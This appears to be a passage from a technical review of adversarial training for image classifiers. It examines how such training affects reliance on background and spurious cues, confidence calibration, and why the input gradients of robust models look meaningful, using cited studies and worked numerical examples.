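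Lower clean accuracy might explain part of this. *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how the size and position of objects affect ImageNet models, cites an earlier finding that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 5 reduced ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%. But training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 reduced it to 54.5%, and the ℓ∞-trained models were less accurate than the ℓ2-trained ones at nearly every step of the series. If lost accuracy were the whole cause, the ℓ∞-trained models should have relied on backgrounds at least as much. The difference between the norms therefore supports the theory. It may also explain why Hesse and colleagues' object-focus score barely changed, if most of their robust models were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, as is customary on ImageNet.

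Adding noise to either the object or its surroundings gave similar results. In the ℓ2-trained models, noise on the object mattered less relative to noise on the surroundings as the budget grew. The ℓ∞-trained models showed this pattern on RIVAL10 (ten classes) but not on Salient ImageNet-1M (1,000 classes). Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the scale of the cue explains the difference. Ten broad classes tend to have very different backgrounds, so turning one background into another takes a large change. Among 1,000 classes, a small change may be enough to make a background match the wrong class. This explanation fits the theory, but they did not measure the scale of the cues.

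They also compared accuracy on ImageNet-C, which corrupts images but keeps their usual backgrounds, with accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, and by more than that on ObjectNet. This is weaker evidence about backgrounds, because ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the objects' rotation. Accuracy on a difficult test may also fall more than proportionally in any model that gets worse, whatever cues it uses.

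A model that relies on backgrounds may still have learned the core features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a standard ImageNet model scored 92% on objects without a background but 86% on objects with random backgrounds. Retraining only the last layer on images with random backgrounds reduced this reliance. In the Waterbirds test, the new last layer learned from data in which the background was nearly always a reliable guide, so the result partly reflects that data. The same retraining might work for adversarially trained networks. *Corner Cases* also cites a later study in which a model's training data affected its reliance on spurious cues more than its training method did.

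The theory also implies that a large cue should protect a model from attacks as long as the cue stays reliable. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting CIFAR-10 images red for five classes and green for the other five, with a varying share of exceptions. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They trained ResNet-18 networks in the ordinary way and attacked them on images with the same tints. Accuracy rose with the tint's reliability, by up to four times as much under attack as on clean images. Contrary to some earlier claims, then, spurious cues do not always make models easier to attack.

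One of their results remains unexplained. In some cases, ℓ∞ training seemed to make a network rely less on backgrounds than standard training did. The theory can explain why an ℓ∞-trained model would ignore a cue, but not why it would use the cue less than a standard model does.

### When perturbations reduce reliance on a cue

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identify conditions under which adversarial training can make a model rely more on misleading cues. They studied linear classifiers on artificial data with one core feature and one spurious cue. Their analysis considers how easy each feature is to learn and how often the cue agrees with the label in training. Each feature's values form two clusters, and the feature is easier to learn when the clusters are further apart relative to their spread. To keep the mathematics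 manageable, they trained one classifier on clean data, used it to compute a perturbation, and trained another classifier on the perturbed data. They then compared the two on test data where the cue carried no information about the label.

When the cue agreed with the label only moderately often, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the test data over a wide range of conditions. When the cue nearly always agreed with the label, they helped only if the core feature was easier to learn than the cue. If the cue was easier, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations made the classifier worse. ℓ2 perturbations showed no reliable benefit.

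A rough calculation shows why the reliability of the cue matters. Suppose the core feature averages 1.5, where positive values point towards the correct label, and the cue averages +2 when it is right and −2 when it is wrong. If the cue is right 75% of the time, its average signal is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 lowers both signals by 0.1, which removes 10% of the cue's signal but only 7% of the core feature's. A classifier trained on the attacked data should therefore shift towards the core feature. If the cue is right 95% of the time, its average signal is 1.8 and the attack removes only 6% of it, so the classifier should shift towards the cue.

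An ℓ2 attack instead changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Because the cue is sometimes wrong, its values vary more, so a classifier gives it less weight than it would based on the cue's average signal alone. The attack therefore removes a smaller share of the cue's signal than of the core feature's, which makes the cue relatively more useful.

Wang, Pan and Wang repeated the comparison with full adversarial training on the artificial data and found the same pattern. They calculated the changes in accuracy for a very small budget of 0.01, with clusters centred between 0.5 and 3 from zero. They did not test photographs, where it is hard to measure how easily a model can learn each feature. Their results could explain why ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced background reliance in Moayeri and colleagues' networks, but checking this would require estimating how strong and reliable the backgrounds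 were.

### Cues small enough to erase

Adversarial training most clearly stops a model from relying on a cue when the whole cue fits within the perturbation budget. In one experiment in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) added a faint random pattern to every CIFAR-10 training image. All images of a class got the same pattern, which changed no pixel value by more than 8/255. A standard ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 10.1% on clean test images, about the same as guessing among the ten classes. It had apparently learned the patterns instead of the objects. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 84.6%, almost the same as the 85.2% it reached when trained on images without the patterns. Training with random noise of the same maximum size reached only 27.6%, so the search for harmful alterations was essential.

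Each original image lies within 8/255 of its altered version, so the attack can remove the pattern completely. A model that classifies the altered image correctly under every change within the attack's budget must therefore also classify the original correctly. This guarantee fails if the pattern is larger than the budget.

More recent planted cues are harder to remove. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) describes a method that designs cues against an adversarially trained model so that they survive adversarial training. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training on its altered images, 21.5 points below training on the originals. The implied 96% for the originals is typical of standard training on CIFAR-10. If that baseline did use standard training, part of the gap is probably the drop in accuracy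 that adversarial training usually causes.

### Directing the attack at the cue

Large cues require a different attack. Tao and colleagues showed this with images that place a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 picture, where either half reveals the label. Standard networks use only the digit, which is easier, so their accuracy drops to about 49% when the digits are random, roughly what guessing between two classes would give. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 over the whole image, but it didn't help. An attack of that size can ruin the CIFAR picture but can't erase a high-contrast digit. Tao and colleagues instead let the attack change the digit completely but not the picture. A VGG-16 network trained this way scored 91.2% with random digits. However, someone had to decide in advance which half was the spurious cue.

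Xin, Wang and colleagues (*On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, 2022) tried to direct the attack at the misleading cue without marking the cue by hand. Their training images come from several domains, such as animals on grass and animals on snow. For each domain, they compute a single perturbation that raises the average loss over all the domain's images. Within a domain, the objects vary but the backgrounds are similar, so a shared perturbation should mainly affect the background.

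They relate this to invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features from which the same final classifier works best in every domain. For small budgets, ordinary adversarial training roughly adds a penalty on the average size of the input gradients. A shared perturbation instead penalises the size of the average gradient, in which directions specific to single images largely cancel out. The penalty in invariant risk minimisation is, apart from a constant term, the square of a reweighted version of the shared-perturbation penalty.

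Xin and colleagues compared the methods on coloured digits, where colour is the spurious cue, and on NICO, a set of photographs of objects in different contexts. On the digits, standard training scored 58.5%, ordinary adversarial training 57.9% and the shared perturbations 68.4%. On NICO, the scores were 72.1%, 70.5% and 72.6%, with uncertainties of up to 1.7 points, so the shared perturbations had no clear advantage over standard training. On a test with random backgrounds, like Moayeri and colleagues', the shared perturbations scored 72.6% and standard training 71.9%, a difference that could easily be chance with 4,185 test images.

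The large gain on coloured digits depended on how Xin and colleagues chose among models trained with different settings. For this data set, they picked the models that did best on the test domain itself. In the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed, this gave an accuracy of 47.5% for shared perturbations and 30.0% for standard training, while guessing between the two classes would give 50%. When they chose models by accuracy on the training domains, the scores were 10.2% and 10.0%. A developer could not have told from the training domains alone which models relied less on colour, and would have needed labelled examples in which the cue fails.

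## Does it make a model's confidence more trustworthy?

A classifier that mistakes a camel on grass for a cow does less harm if its confidence is 40% than if it is 99%, because the user then knows to check the answer. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training makes a model's confidence more trustworthy. Grabinski and colleagues concluded from their 71 pairs that robust models are less overconfident than standard ones, and better calibrated on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues found that most of the robust models on RobustBench are worse calibrated than a standard model because their confidence is too low. Both groups took their robust models from the same leaderboard, so their findings probably conflict because they used different measures or different standard models.

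### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into groups by confidence, often 15 groups of equal width, and finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − mean confidence|.

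Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 54 of them right, which is 90%. It makes another 40 with 70% confidence and gets 32 right, which is 80%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. The model's overall accuracy (86%) almost equals its mean confidence (85%), because it is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second.

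Overconfidence usually means that confidence is higher than accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues use the word for a model's mean confidence on its wrong answers, which would ideally be zero. This "confidence on errors" falls whenever a model becomes less confident about everything, even if its confidence was already too low. A model can therefore have lower confidence on errors and worse calibration at the same time, as in this invented example:

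| | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Mean confidence | 98% | 65% |
| Mean confidence on right answers | 99.5% | 69% |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 70% | 40% |
| ECE | 3 to 4 points | at least 20 points |

The ECE is at least the gap between overall accuracy and mean confidence, which is 3 points for the standard model and 20 for the robust one. It is at most the average distance between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. This is because grouping predictions can cancel some of these distances but can't add to them. For the standard model, the upper limit is 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 4 points.

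Temperature scaling corrects confidence that is generally too high or too low. It divides all of a model's scores by one number, the temperature. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 give the top class a probability of 87%. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 67%, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 98%. One number can't fully correct a model that is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

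### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues measured an ECE of 4% for a standard model and 21% on average for models trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The temperature that gave the lowest ECE was below one for most of the robust models, so their confidence had been too low. Temperature scaling greatly reduced the difference in ECE between robust and standard models but did not remove it.

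Adversarial training may not be responsible for all of this underconfidence. The worst-calibrated model had an ECE of 70% and an accuracy of about 85%, so its mean confidence must have been around 15%, barely above the 10% of a uniform prediction over ten classes. This network normalises its internal features and its final weights, which limits how far apart its scores can be. If all ten scores had to lie between −1 and 1, for example, softmax could never give a class more than 45%. When Grabinski and colleagues trained the same design without adversarial examples, its confidence was also unusually low. But one such model can't explain an average of 21% across several dozen models.

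Models trained against ℓ2 attacks show a similar pattern, although RobustBench suggests in its main text that they can be better calibrated than standard models. According to its appendix, most are underconfident and have a higher ECE than the standard model, with or without temperature scaling. One exception has an ECE of 1.41% before scaling, compared with 3.71% for the standard model. The other has an ECE of 1.00% after scaling, compared with 1.11%, a difference too small to matter.

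Grabinski and colleagues report almost the opposite. Their mean ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images is 67% for standard models and 19% for robust ones. The robust figure is close to RobustBench's 21%, so the two groups disagree almost entirely about standard models, for which one reports 4% and the other 67%.

The ECE of 0.67 that Grabinski and colleagues report for standard models cannot be an ordinary ECE. Most of these models have a clean accuracy of about 95%, so their wrong answers can add at most about 0.05 to the ECE. The right answers would have to supply the other 0.62, which would require a mean confidence of 35% or less on those answers. But Grabinski and colleagues describe the models as highly confident in nearly all their predictions. An ordinary ECE should also change a great deal under PGD, because the attack makes standard models get nearly every image wrong, but the reported figure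 only rises to 0.68.

The number looks more like a standard model's confidence on errors, which is 70% in the invented example. Two calculations would produce something similar, though both are guesses from the published numbers. The paper's ECE formula includes an exponent, and if the exponent is very large, the formula gives the largest gap in any single group, which a handful of predictions can determine. Or the calculation may have subtracted the shortfall in confidence on right answers from the confidence on errors, without weighting them by how often each kind of answer occurs. In the example, that would give 0.70 − 0.005, or about 0.69, for the standard model and 0.40 − 0.31, or 0.09, for the robust one.

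The standard models are also a weak basis for comparison. Some of the robust models were trained with external data, but none of the standard models were. In ten of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs, the robust model has higher clean accuracy than its standard counterpart, which is unusual. For example, WideResNet-70-16 reaches 92.23% with adversarial training and extra images but 87.91% with standard training. The standard models were also trained with a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.01, 20 times the value that Grabinski and colleagues used when they trained robust networks themselves. Weight decay can change a model's confidence, so some of the differences within pairs may come from the training recipe.

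The finding that robust models are less confident in their errors is better supported. It appears on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, as one would expect from the general underconfidence that Croce and colleagues measured. Grabinski and colleagues themselves acknowledge that robust models are not always better calibrated on clean data.

### The re-run on ImageNet

Hesse and colleagues re-ran the ImageNet part of this comparison with ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50-2. Adversarial training lowered the mean ECE from 0.27 for the standard models to 0.09 for the robust ones, but it slightly raised the average calibration error in the researchers' larger comparison of 11 pairs.

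The choice of standard models probably explains the conflict. In another re-run, Hesse and colleagues measured five standard ResNets, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and found a mean ECE of only 0.04. If the 0.27 came from the same versions of those two networks, WideResNet-50-2 would need an implausible ECE above 0.6. In the larger comparison, which includes two of the three architectures, adversarial training instead raises the combined calibration error, from 0.0021 to 0.0037 for ResNet-50 and from 0.0023 to 0.0027 for WideResNet-50-2. These values are on a different scale from the ECE, but a change of scale alone wouldn't make the standard models look better.

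Overconfidence can't explain the figure of 0.27 either. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so the ECE of a model that is overconfident throughout is at most its error rate. The standard versions of the three networks usually have error rates of about 30%, 24% and 22%, which average 25%. At least one of the standard models in the re-run must therefore have been strongly underconfident on many images.

Newer training recipes could have this effect. Many of them blend training images or lower the label's target probability from 100%, and both changes discourage high confidence. Model libraries often hold several versions of a network under the same name. For example, Grabinski and colleagues list a standard ResNet-50 with 80.37% accuracy on ImageNet, while the one in Hesse and colleagues' larger comparison has 76%. If the re-run used newer versions like the first, it mostly measured the effect of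 a modern recipe.

Training recipes can change calibration a great deal without adversarial examples. The A1 recipe raised the mean ECE of the five ResNets from 0.04 to 0.08, and A2, a shorter version of it, raised it to 0.10. Four sizes of MnasNet, a small network for mobile phones, have combined calibration errors of 0.0041, 0.0185, 0.0022 and 0.0187 in order of size. Size can't explain this pattern, but a mixture of old and new recipes could. Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error (0.07). The ImageNet results therefore don't show a reliable effect in either direction.

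### Why confidence is too low on ordinary images

The underconfidence on CIFAR-10 follows naturally from the training objective. Suppose a model has to choose between two classes and is right about a certain kind of image with probability a. If it gives its answer a confidence of c, its average cross-entropy loss is

−a ln(c) − (1 − a) ln(1 − c),

which is lowest when c equals a. A model that is right 60% of the time has an average loss of 0.67 at 60% confidence and 1.58 at 98% confidence. Minimising the loss therefore pushes confidence towards accuracy on the images used in training.

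Adversarial training fits a model's confidence to attacked images. A model might get 60% of attacked images right and 85% of clean ones, in which case training favours a confidence of about 60%. The model also learns to keep its output nearly constant within the perturbation budget, so its confidence can't rise much when the attack is absent. Its confidence on clean images is therefore not far above 60%, even though it gets 85% of them right. This gap is similar to the average expected calibration error (ECE) on RobustBench.

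Standard training tends to cause the opposite error, overconfidence. The standard network that Sanyal and colleagues trained got 99.98% of its training images right. Such a model can still reduce the loss by pushing its confidence closer to 100%, which makes it slightly overconfident on test images, where it is right about 95% of the time. Its average overconfidence on those images can't exceed about five percentage points, because confidence can't go above 100%.

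The few robust models that are overconfident support this explanation. Croce and colleagues found one among the models trained against ℓ∞ attacks and two among those trained against ℓ2 attacks. All three were trained to move the decision boundary as far as possible from each image, instead of using a fixed attack budget. An image that is easy to attack then need not face attacks of the full usual size, so training should lower the model's confidence less. However, the three models may also differ from the others in other ways. A better test would be to train the same network with several budgets and measure its confidence on clean images each time.

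### Corrupted images

Low confidence is more useful when accuracy drops. A standard model tends to stay confident on noisy or blurred images even though it gets more of them wrong. Kireev and colleagues measured this on the ResNet-18 networks they had trained with small perturbation budgets. They trained both the standard and the robust models themselves, so extra data and mismatched library versions can't explain the result.

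| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images (%) | CIFAR-10, ECE on corrupted images (%) | ImageNet-100, ECE on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 16.6 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.7 | 10.8 | 12.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 83.4 | 10.5 | 9.4 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the ECE by about six points, but higher accuracy could account for the whole improvement, so the robust models were not necessarily more cautious. If the standard model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on corrupted images was its accuracy plus its ECE (74.6 + 16.6), or about 91%. A model with the same mean confidence and an accuracy of 82.7% would have a gap of only 8.5 points between the two, which is less than the 10.8% ECE measured for the ℓ∞-trained model.

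Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence by a single factor, gives a fairer comparison. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the standard model's ECE from 16.6% to 11.3%, close to the unscaled ℓ∞-trained model's 10.8%. It also reduced the ℓ∞-trained model's ECE to 6.7%. Adversarial training therefore improves calibration on these images beyond what temperature scaling can do alone, though temperature scaling alone provides most of the improvement that adversarial training alone does.

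The ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images tended to keep falling as the ℓ∞ budget grew, even beyond the budget that gave the highest accuracy. Kireev and colleagues point out that this is partly expected. A classifier that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would be right 10% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help distinguish its correct predictions from its wrong ones. Models trained with larger budgets move some way toward these uniform probabilities.

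The benefit did not carry over reliably to ImageNet-100. The ℓ2-trained model had a slightly lower ECE than the standard model, and the ℓ∞-trained model had a higher one. Accuracy on corrupted images barely changed in either case, so it did little to close the gap between confidence and accuracy. Kireev and colleagues chose the perturbation budgets based on accuracy on corrupted images, and a different budget might have been better for calibration.

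Adversarial training can make calibration worse on clean images and better on corrupted ones. A model whose confidence stays near 70% is underconfident if it is right 85% of the time and well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time. A model whose confidence stays near 95% is overconfident when its accuracy falls below that. Which model is better calibrated depends partly on how difficult the images are.

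### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Someone who wants to check only the doubtful answers needs right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The ECE doesn't measure whether they do. A model that gives every answer 85% confidence and is right 85% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to check.

A more suitable measure is the AUC, short for area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. A value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have the higher confidence. Grabinski and colleagues report the AUC for several CIFAR-10 models of two architectures:

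| Model | Clean images | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, standard | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18, adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| PreActResNet-18, adversarial, modified pooling | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| WideResNet-28-10, standard | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial, learned activation | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |

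On clean images, the standard models' confidence separates right from wrong answers slightly better. Averaged over all the CIFAR pairs, standard and adversarially trained models do about equally well. Adversarial training lowers confidence on errors, but it also lowers confidence on right answers, so errors on clean images are no easier to spot.

Under PGD, the difference between standard and robust models is large. The attack pushes a standard model towards wrong answers with very high confidence, and the few answers that stay right are close to flipping, so confidence is higher on wrong answers than on right ones. The same attack can't change a robust model's output as much, and the images it does flip usually end up with low confidence. Rejecting low-confidence answers would catch many of these errors. However, an attacker who knew about the rejection rule could search for alterations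 that keep confidence high, which PGD does not do deliberately.

Grabinski and colleagues suspect the advantage is partly specific to the attacks used in training. They tested whether confidence could separate right answers on clean images from wrong answers on attacked ones. Under PGD attacks, it did so well for robust models but failed completely for standard ones. Under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, it worked almost as well for standard models as for robust ones. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, confidence separated right from wrong answers somewhat better for robust models on average, but worse on corruptions that alter colour or brightness, such as fog and reduced contrast, which also reduce these models' accuracy.

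The table includes two changes to the network's design. The modified pooling layer removes high frequencies before it shrinks the network's internal image, which avoids distortions from coarse sampling. The learned activation replaces the fixed function that each neuron applies to its input. Both adversarially trained models with a modified design have a higher AUC than the unmodified model with the same architecture, which suggests that robustness doesn't determine the quality of a model's confidence. But each change appears in only one row, and the training recipes also differ. On corrupted images, neither change made much difference.

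### Images from none of the known classes

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 assigns one of ten classes to any image, even a photograph of a house number. None of the classes is correct for that photograph, so the classifier's confidence should be low. Calibration on the test set doesn't guarantee low confidence on such images, because every test image belongs to one of the ten classes.

Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on three sets of unfamiliar images: CIFAR-100, the house numbers of SVHN and a collection of textures. They measured how well confidence separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones, again using the AUC. Models trained against ℓ∞ attacks generally did worse than standard models, while those trained against ℓ2 attacks did about as well. Extra training data helped with standard training but gave no similar benefit with adversarial training.

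The generally low confidence of ℓ∞ models doesn't ensure a good result, because the test depends on the difference in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images. If a model's confidence is about 60% on a photograph of a cat and 50% on a house number, the two are hard to tell apart, even though 50% is more sensible than the figure a standard model might give. Lowering the threshold doesn't help when the confidence values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap.

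An ℓ2-trained model did better than the standard one, but it was trained both to resist attacks on familiar images and to keep its confidence low on unfamiliar images, even when an attacker tried to raise it. Its advantage therefore probably comes from the training on unfamiliar images rather than from robustness on familiar ones.

### Does one cause the other?

Some evidence links robustness to calibration within a single model. According to Grabinski and colleagues' summary, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving calibration through the relationship with adversarial robustness* that a standard model is badly calibrated on the images that are easiest to attack. If the ease of attack caused the poor calibration, making those images harder to attack should improve the model's calibration on them.

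But both could result from how difficult an image is. A blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog is likely to lie near the decision boundary, so a small alteration changes the answer. A model trained to near certainty will also be too confident about this sort of image. Qin and colleagues' remedy fits this explanation. They soften the training labels, more so for images that are easier to attack. This discourages overconfidence where it is most likely, and it can work even if the model doesn't become harder to attack.

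A model's confidence can also affect its measured robustness. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed this for text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Extreme confidence values can hide the gradients that an attack follows, so the attack fails and the model appears robust. When the attacker corrects the temperature first, the attack finds adversarial examples again. Croce and Hein found the same weakness when they tested image classifiers with PGD.

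A study that measures robustness with a simple attack could therefore find a correlation between robustness and calibration that is only an artifact of the attack. AutoAttack reduces this risk because it doesn't rely only on attacks that fail when a model's scores are extreme. The underconfidence of the RobustBench models therefore probably doesn't explain their high robust accuracy. Temperature scaling could correct this underconfidence on clean images without changing any of the models' answers, so they would stay just as robust.

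## Why do the gradients of adversarially trained models look meaningful to people?

PGD computes its attacks from the input gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each value in the image. The gradient has one number per pixel and colour channel, so researchers can display it as a picture. This picture looks like noise for a standard model but often shows the outline of the object for an adversarially trained one, even though the training objective doesn't specify how gradients should look. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

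### What the pictures show

The picture can show the gradient of the loss or of one class's score, such as the score for "hummingbird". A saliency map reduces either gradient to one number per pixel, marking the regions that most affect the output. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) starts from the class-score gradient, takes the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels, and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1. A pixel with gradient values of 0.02, −0.05 and 0.01 gets 0.05 before rescaling. The map shows where the model is sensitive, but not whether a pixel should be brighter or darker to raise the score, or how large the gradient is overall.

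Tsipras and colleagues displayed loss gradients for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet with classes merged into broad groups such as dogs and birds. They processed the gradients only by clipping extreme values and rescaling. The gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people notice, while those of standard networks had no visible pattern.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured this difference by comparing saliency maps from the Transformer Swin-B with the edges in 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The correlation between map strength and edge strength (both on a logarithmic scale) was −0.45 for the standard model and +0.56 for the adversarially trained one. The standard model was therefore most sensitive in flat regions. Its loss gradient was also about 100 times larger,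 with an average ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) of 3,892 against 37.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a finding that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, and argues that adversarial training prevents this. The argument holds for the loss gradient, because ordinary training only lowers the loss at the training images, while adversarial training also limits how fast it rises around them. It doesn't hold for the gradients of the class scores, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same function of the image to every score changes all of these gradients but none of the probabilities, whether or not the image has been attacked. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' networks, loss gradients and class-score gradients had nearly the same correlation with edges, so this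 exception seems to matter little in practice unless someone trains the class-score gradients directly.

### Turning one class into another

The effect is stronger when the perturbations are large. Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a network on a subset of ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 1, then ran PGD from test images with a budget of 40. In a 224 × 224 image, a change of that size typically shifts each color value by about a tenth of its range. The resulting images often looked like they came from another class, and blending one with its original gave a smooth transition between the two. When they used a standard network instead, the result looked like a noisy version of the original.

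This is more surprising than seeing an outline in a single gradient. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so the gradient has to keep pointing towards features of the new class even on images perturbed far beyond the training budget.

### The same effect without adversarial training

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether the effect is peculiar to adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging a network's output f over many noisy copies of the input:

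smoothed output at x = average of f(x + noise), where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

A small alteration to the image barely changes this average, because most noisy copies of the altered image could also have come from the original. Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with σ = 0.5. The network had been trained with random noise but never on adversarial examples. They estimated its gradient from 20 noisy copies at a time and followed it towards a chosen class, again allowing a change of length 40.

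The images came to resemble the chosen class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. Starting from a random blur instead of a photograph also produced recognisable objects, though a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. At a noise level of σ = 1, PGD tended to produce a single coherent object, whereas at σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class across the image.

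Perceptually aligned gradients therefore do not require adversarial training. It is less certain whether they come from robustness, because the gradient of a smoothed network is an average of many gradients, and averaging cancels noise. SmoothGrad, a method for making saliency maps clearer, averages gradients the same way. Kaur and colleagues also judged the images only by eye.

### Why attacks favour small, sparse gradients

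The simplest explanation follows from what an attack does to the loss. Write g for the loss gradient, with one value gᵢ for each value in the image. For a small alteration δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

An ℓ∞ attacker may move every value by up to ε and gains most by moving each one in the direction of its gradient. Each value then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, so

worst-case loss ≈ L(x) + ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = L(x) + ε‖g‖₁.

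When the perturbation budget ε is small, ℓ∞ adversarial training is roughly equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss's input gradient. For ℓ2 attacks, the penalty is ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm.

An example with three-pixel images shows how the two penalties differ. Each pixel value is its brightness relative to mid-grey. Every image of class A is (1, 0.5, 0), and every image of class B is (−1, −0.5, 0). A linear model predicts class A if its score, a weighted sum of the pixels, is positive. The weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. All three models below give class A a score of 1 and class B a score of −1, so they behave identically on unaltered images. Both attacks have a budget of 0.1.

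| Weights | ℓ1 norm | Score lost to ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 norm | Score lost to ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, −0.7) | 2.1 | 0.21 | 1.22 | 0.122 |
| (0.8, 0.4, 0) | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.089 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

Ordinary training does not favour any of the three models. The first gives the third pixel a large weight, although that pixel never varies in the data and so carries no information about the class. An attacker can still change the pixel to alter the model's output. Both kinds of adversarial training remove this weight, but they differ on the second pixel, which carries half as much signal as the first. Under an ℓ∞ attack, a unit of weight on either pixel lets the attacker shift the output by the same amount, so the best model puts all the weight on the first. Under an ℓ2 attack, the best model spreads the weight in proportion to the signal, because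 this gives the shortest weight vector for the same separation between the classes. ℓ∞ training therefore favours sparse gradients, which are zero or nearly zero for most pixels.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the approximation directly. They trained Swin-B on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no attacks, and added a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. The networks below are all Swin-B, and the robust accuracies are under AutoAttack:

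| Training | Clean (%) | Robust, ε = 1/255 (%) | Robust, ε = 4/255 (%) | Correlation of saliency map with edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 51.58 | +0.56 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 56.12 | +0.56 |

The penalty alone reproduced over 90% of adversarial training's robust accuracy and, on average, all of the change in the correlation with edges. The gap between the two methods widened as the perturbation budget grew, as expected, because the penalty approximates adversarial training for small perturbations. This model was trained on neither altered nor noisy images, so the result is better evidence than Kaur and colleagues' that shrinking the gradient is enough to make it look meaningful.

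Such penalties had mostly worked poorly in earlier attempts. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU, a common activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps at zero, which makes a penalty on gradients hard to minimise. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 reached only 6.8% robust accuracy using ReLUs but 30.0% using GELU, a smooth activation function. The GELU network reached a similar 32.6% with adversarial training.

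### A theorem for small budgets

Lunk and colleagues proved a precise version of the sparsity argument for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. The training they analysed minimises the ordinary loss, plus ε times a measure of how far the output can move in the harmful direction within the budget, plus λ times a weight decay term. They let the number of training examples n and the number of neurons grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. The trained networks then approach a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary loss and, among all classifiers that achieve this, the lowest value of

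average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α × complexity of f.

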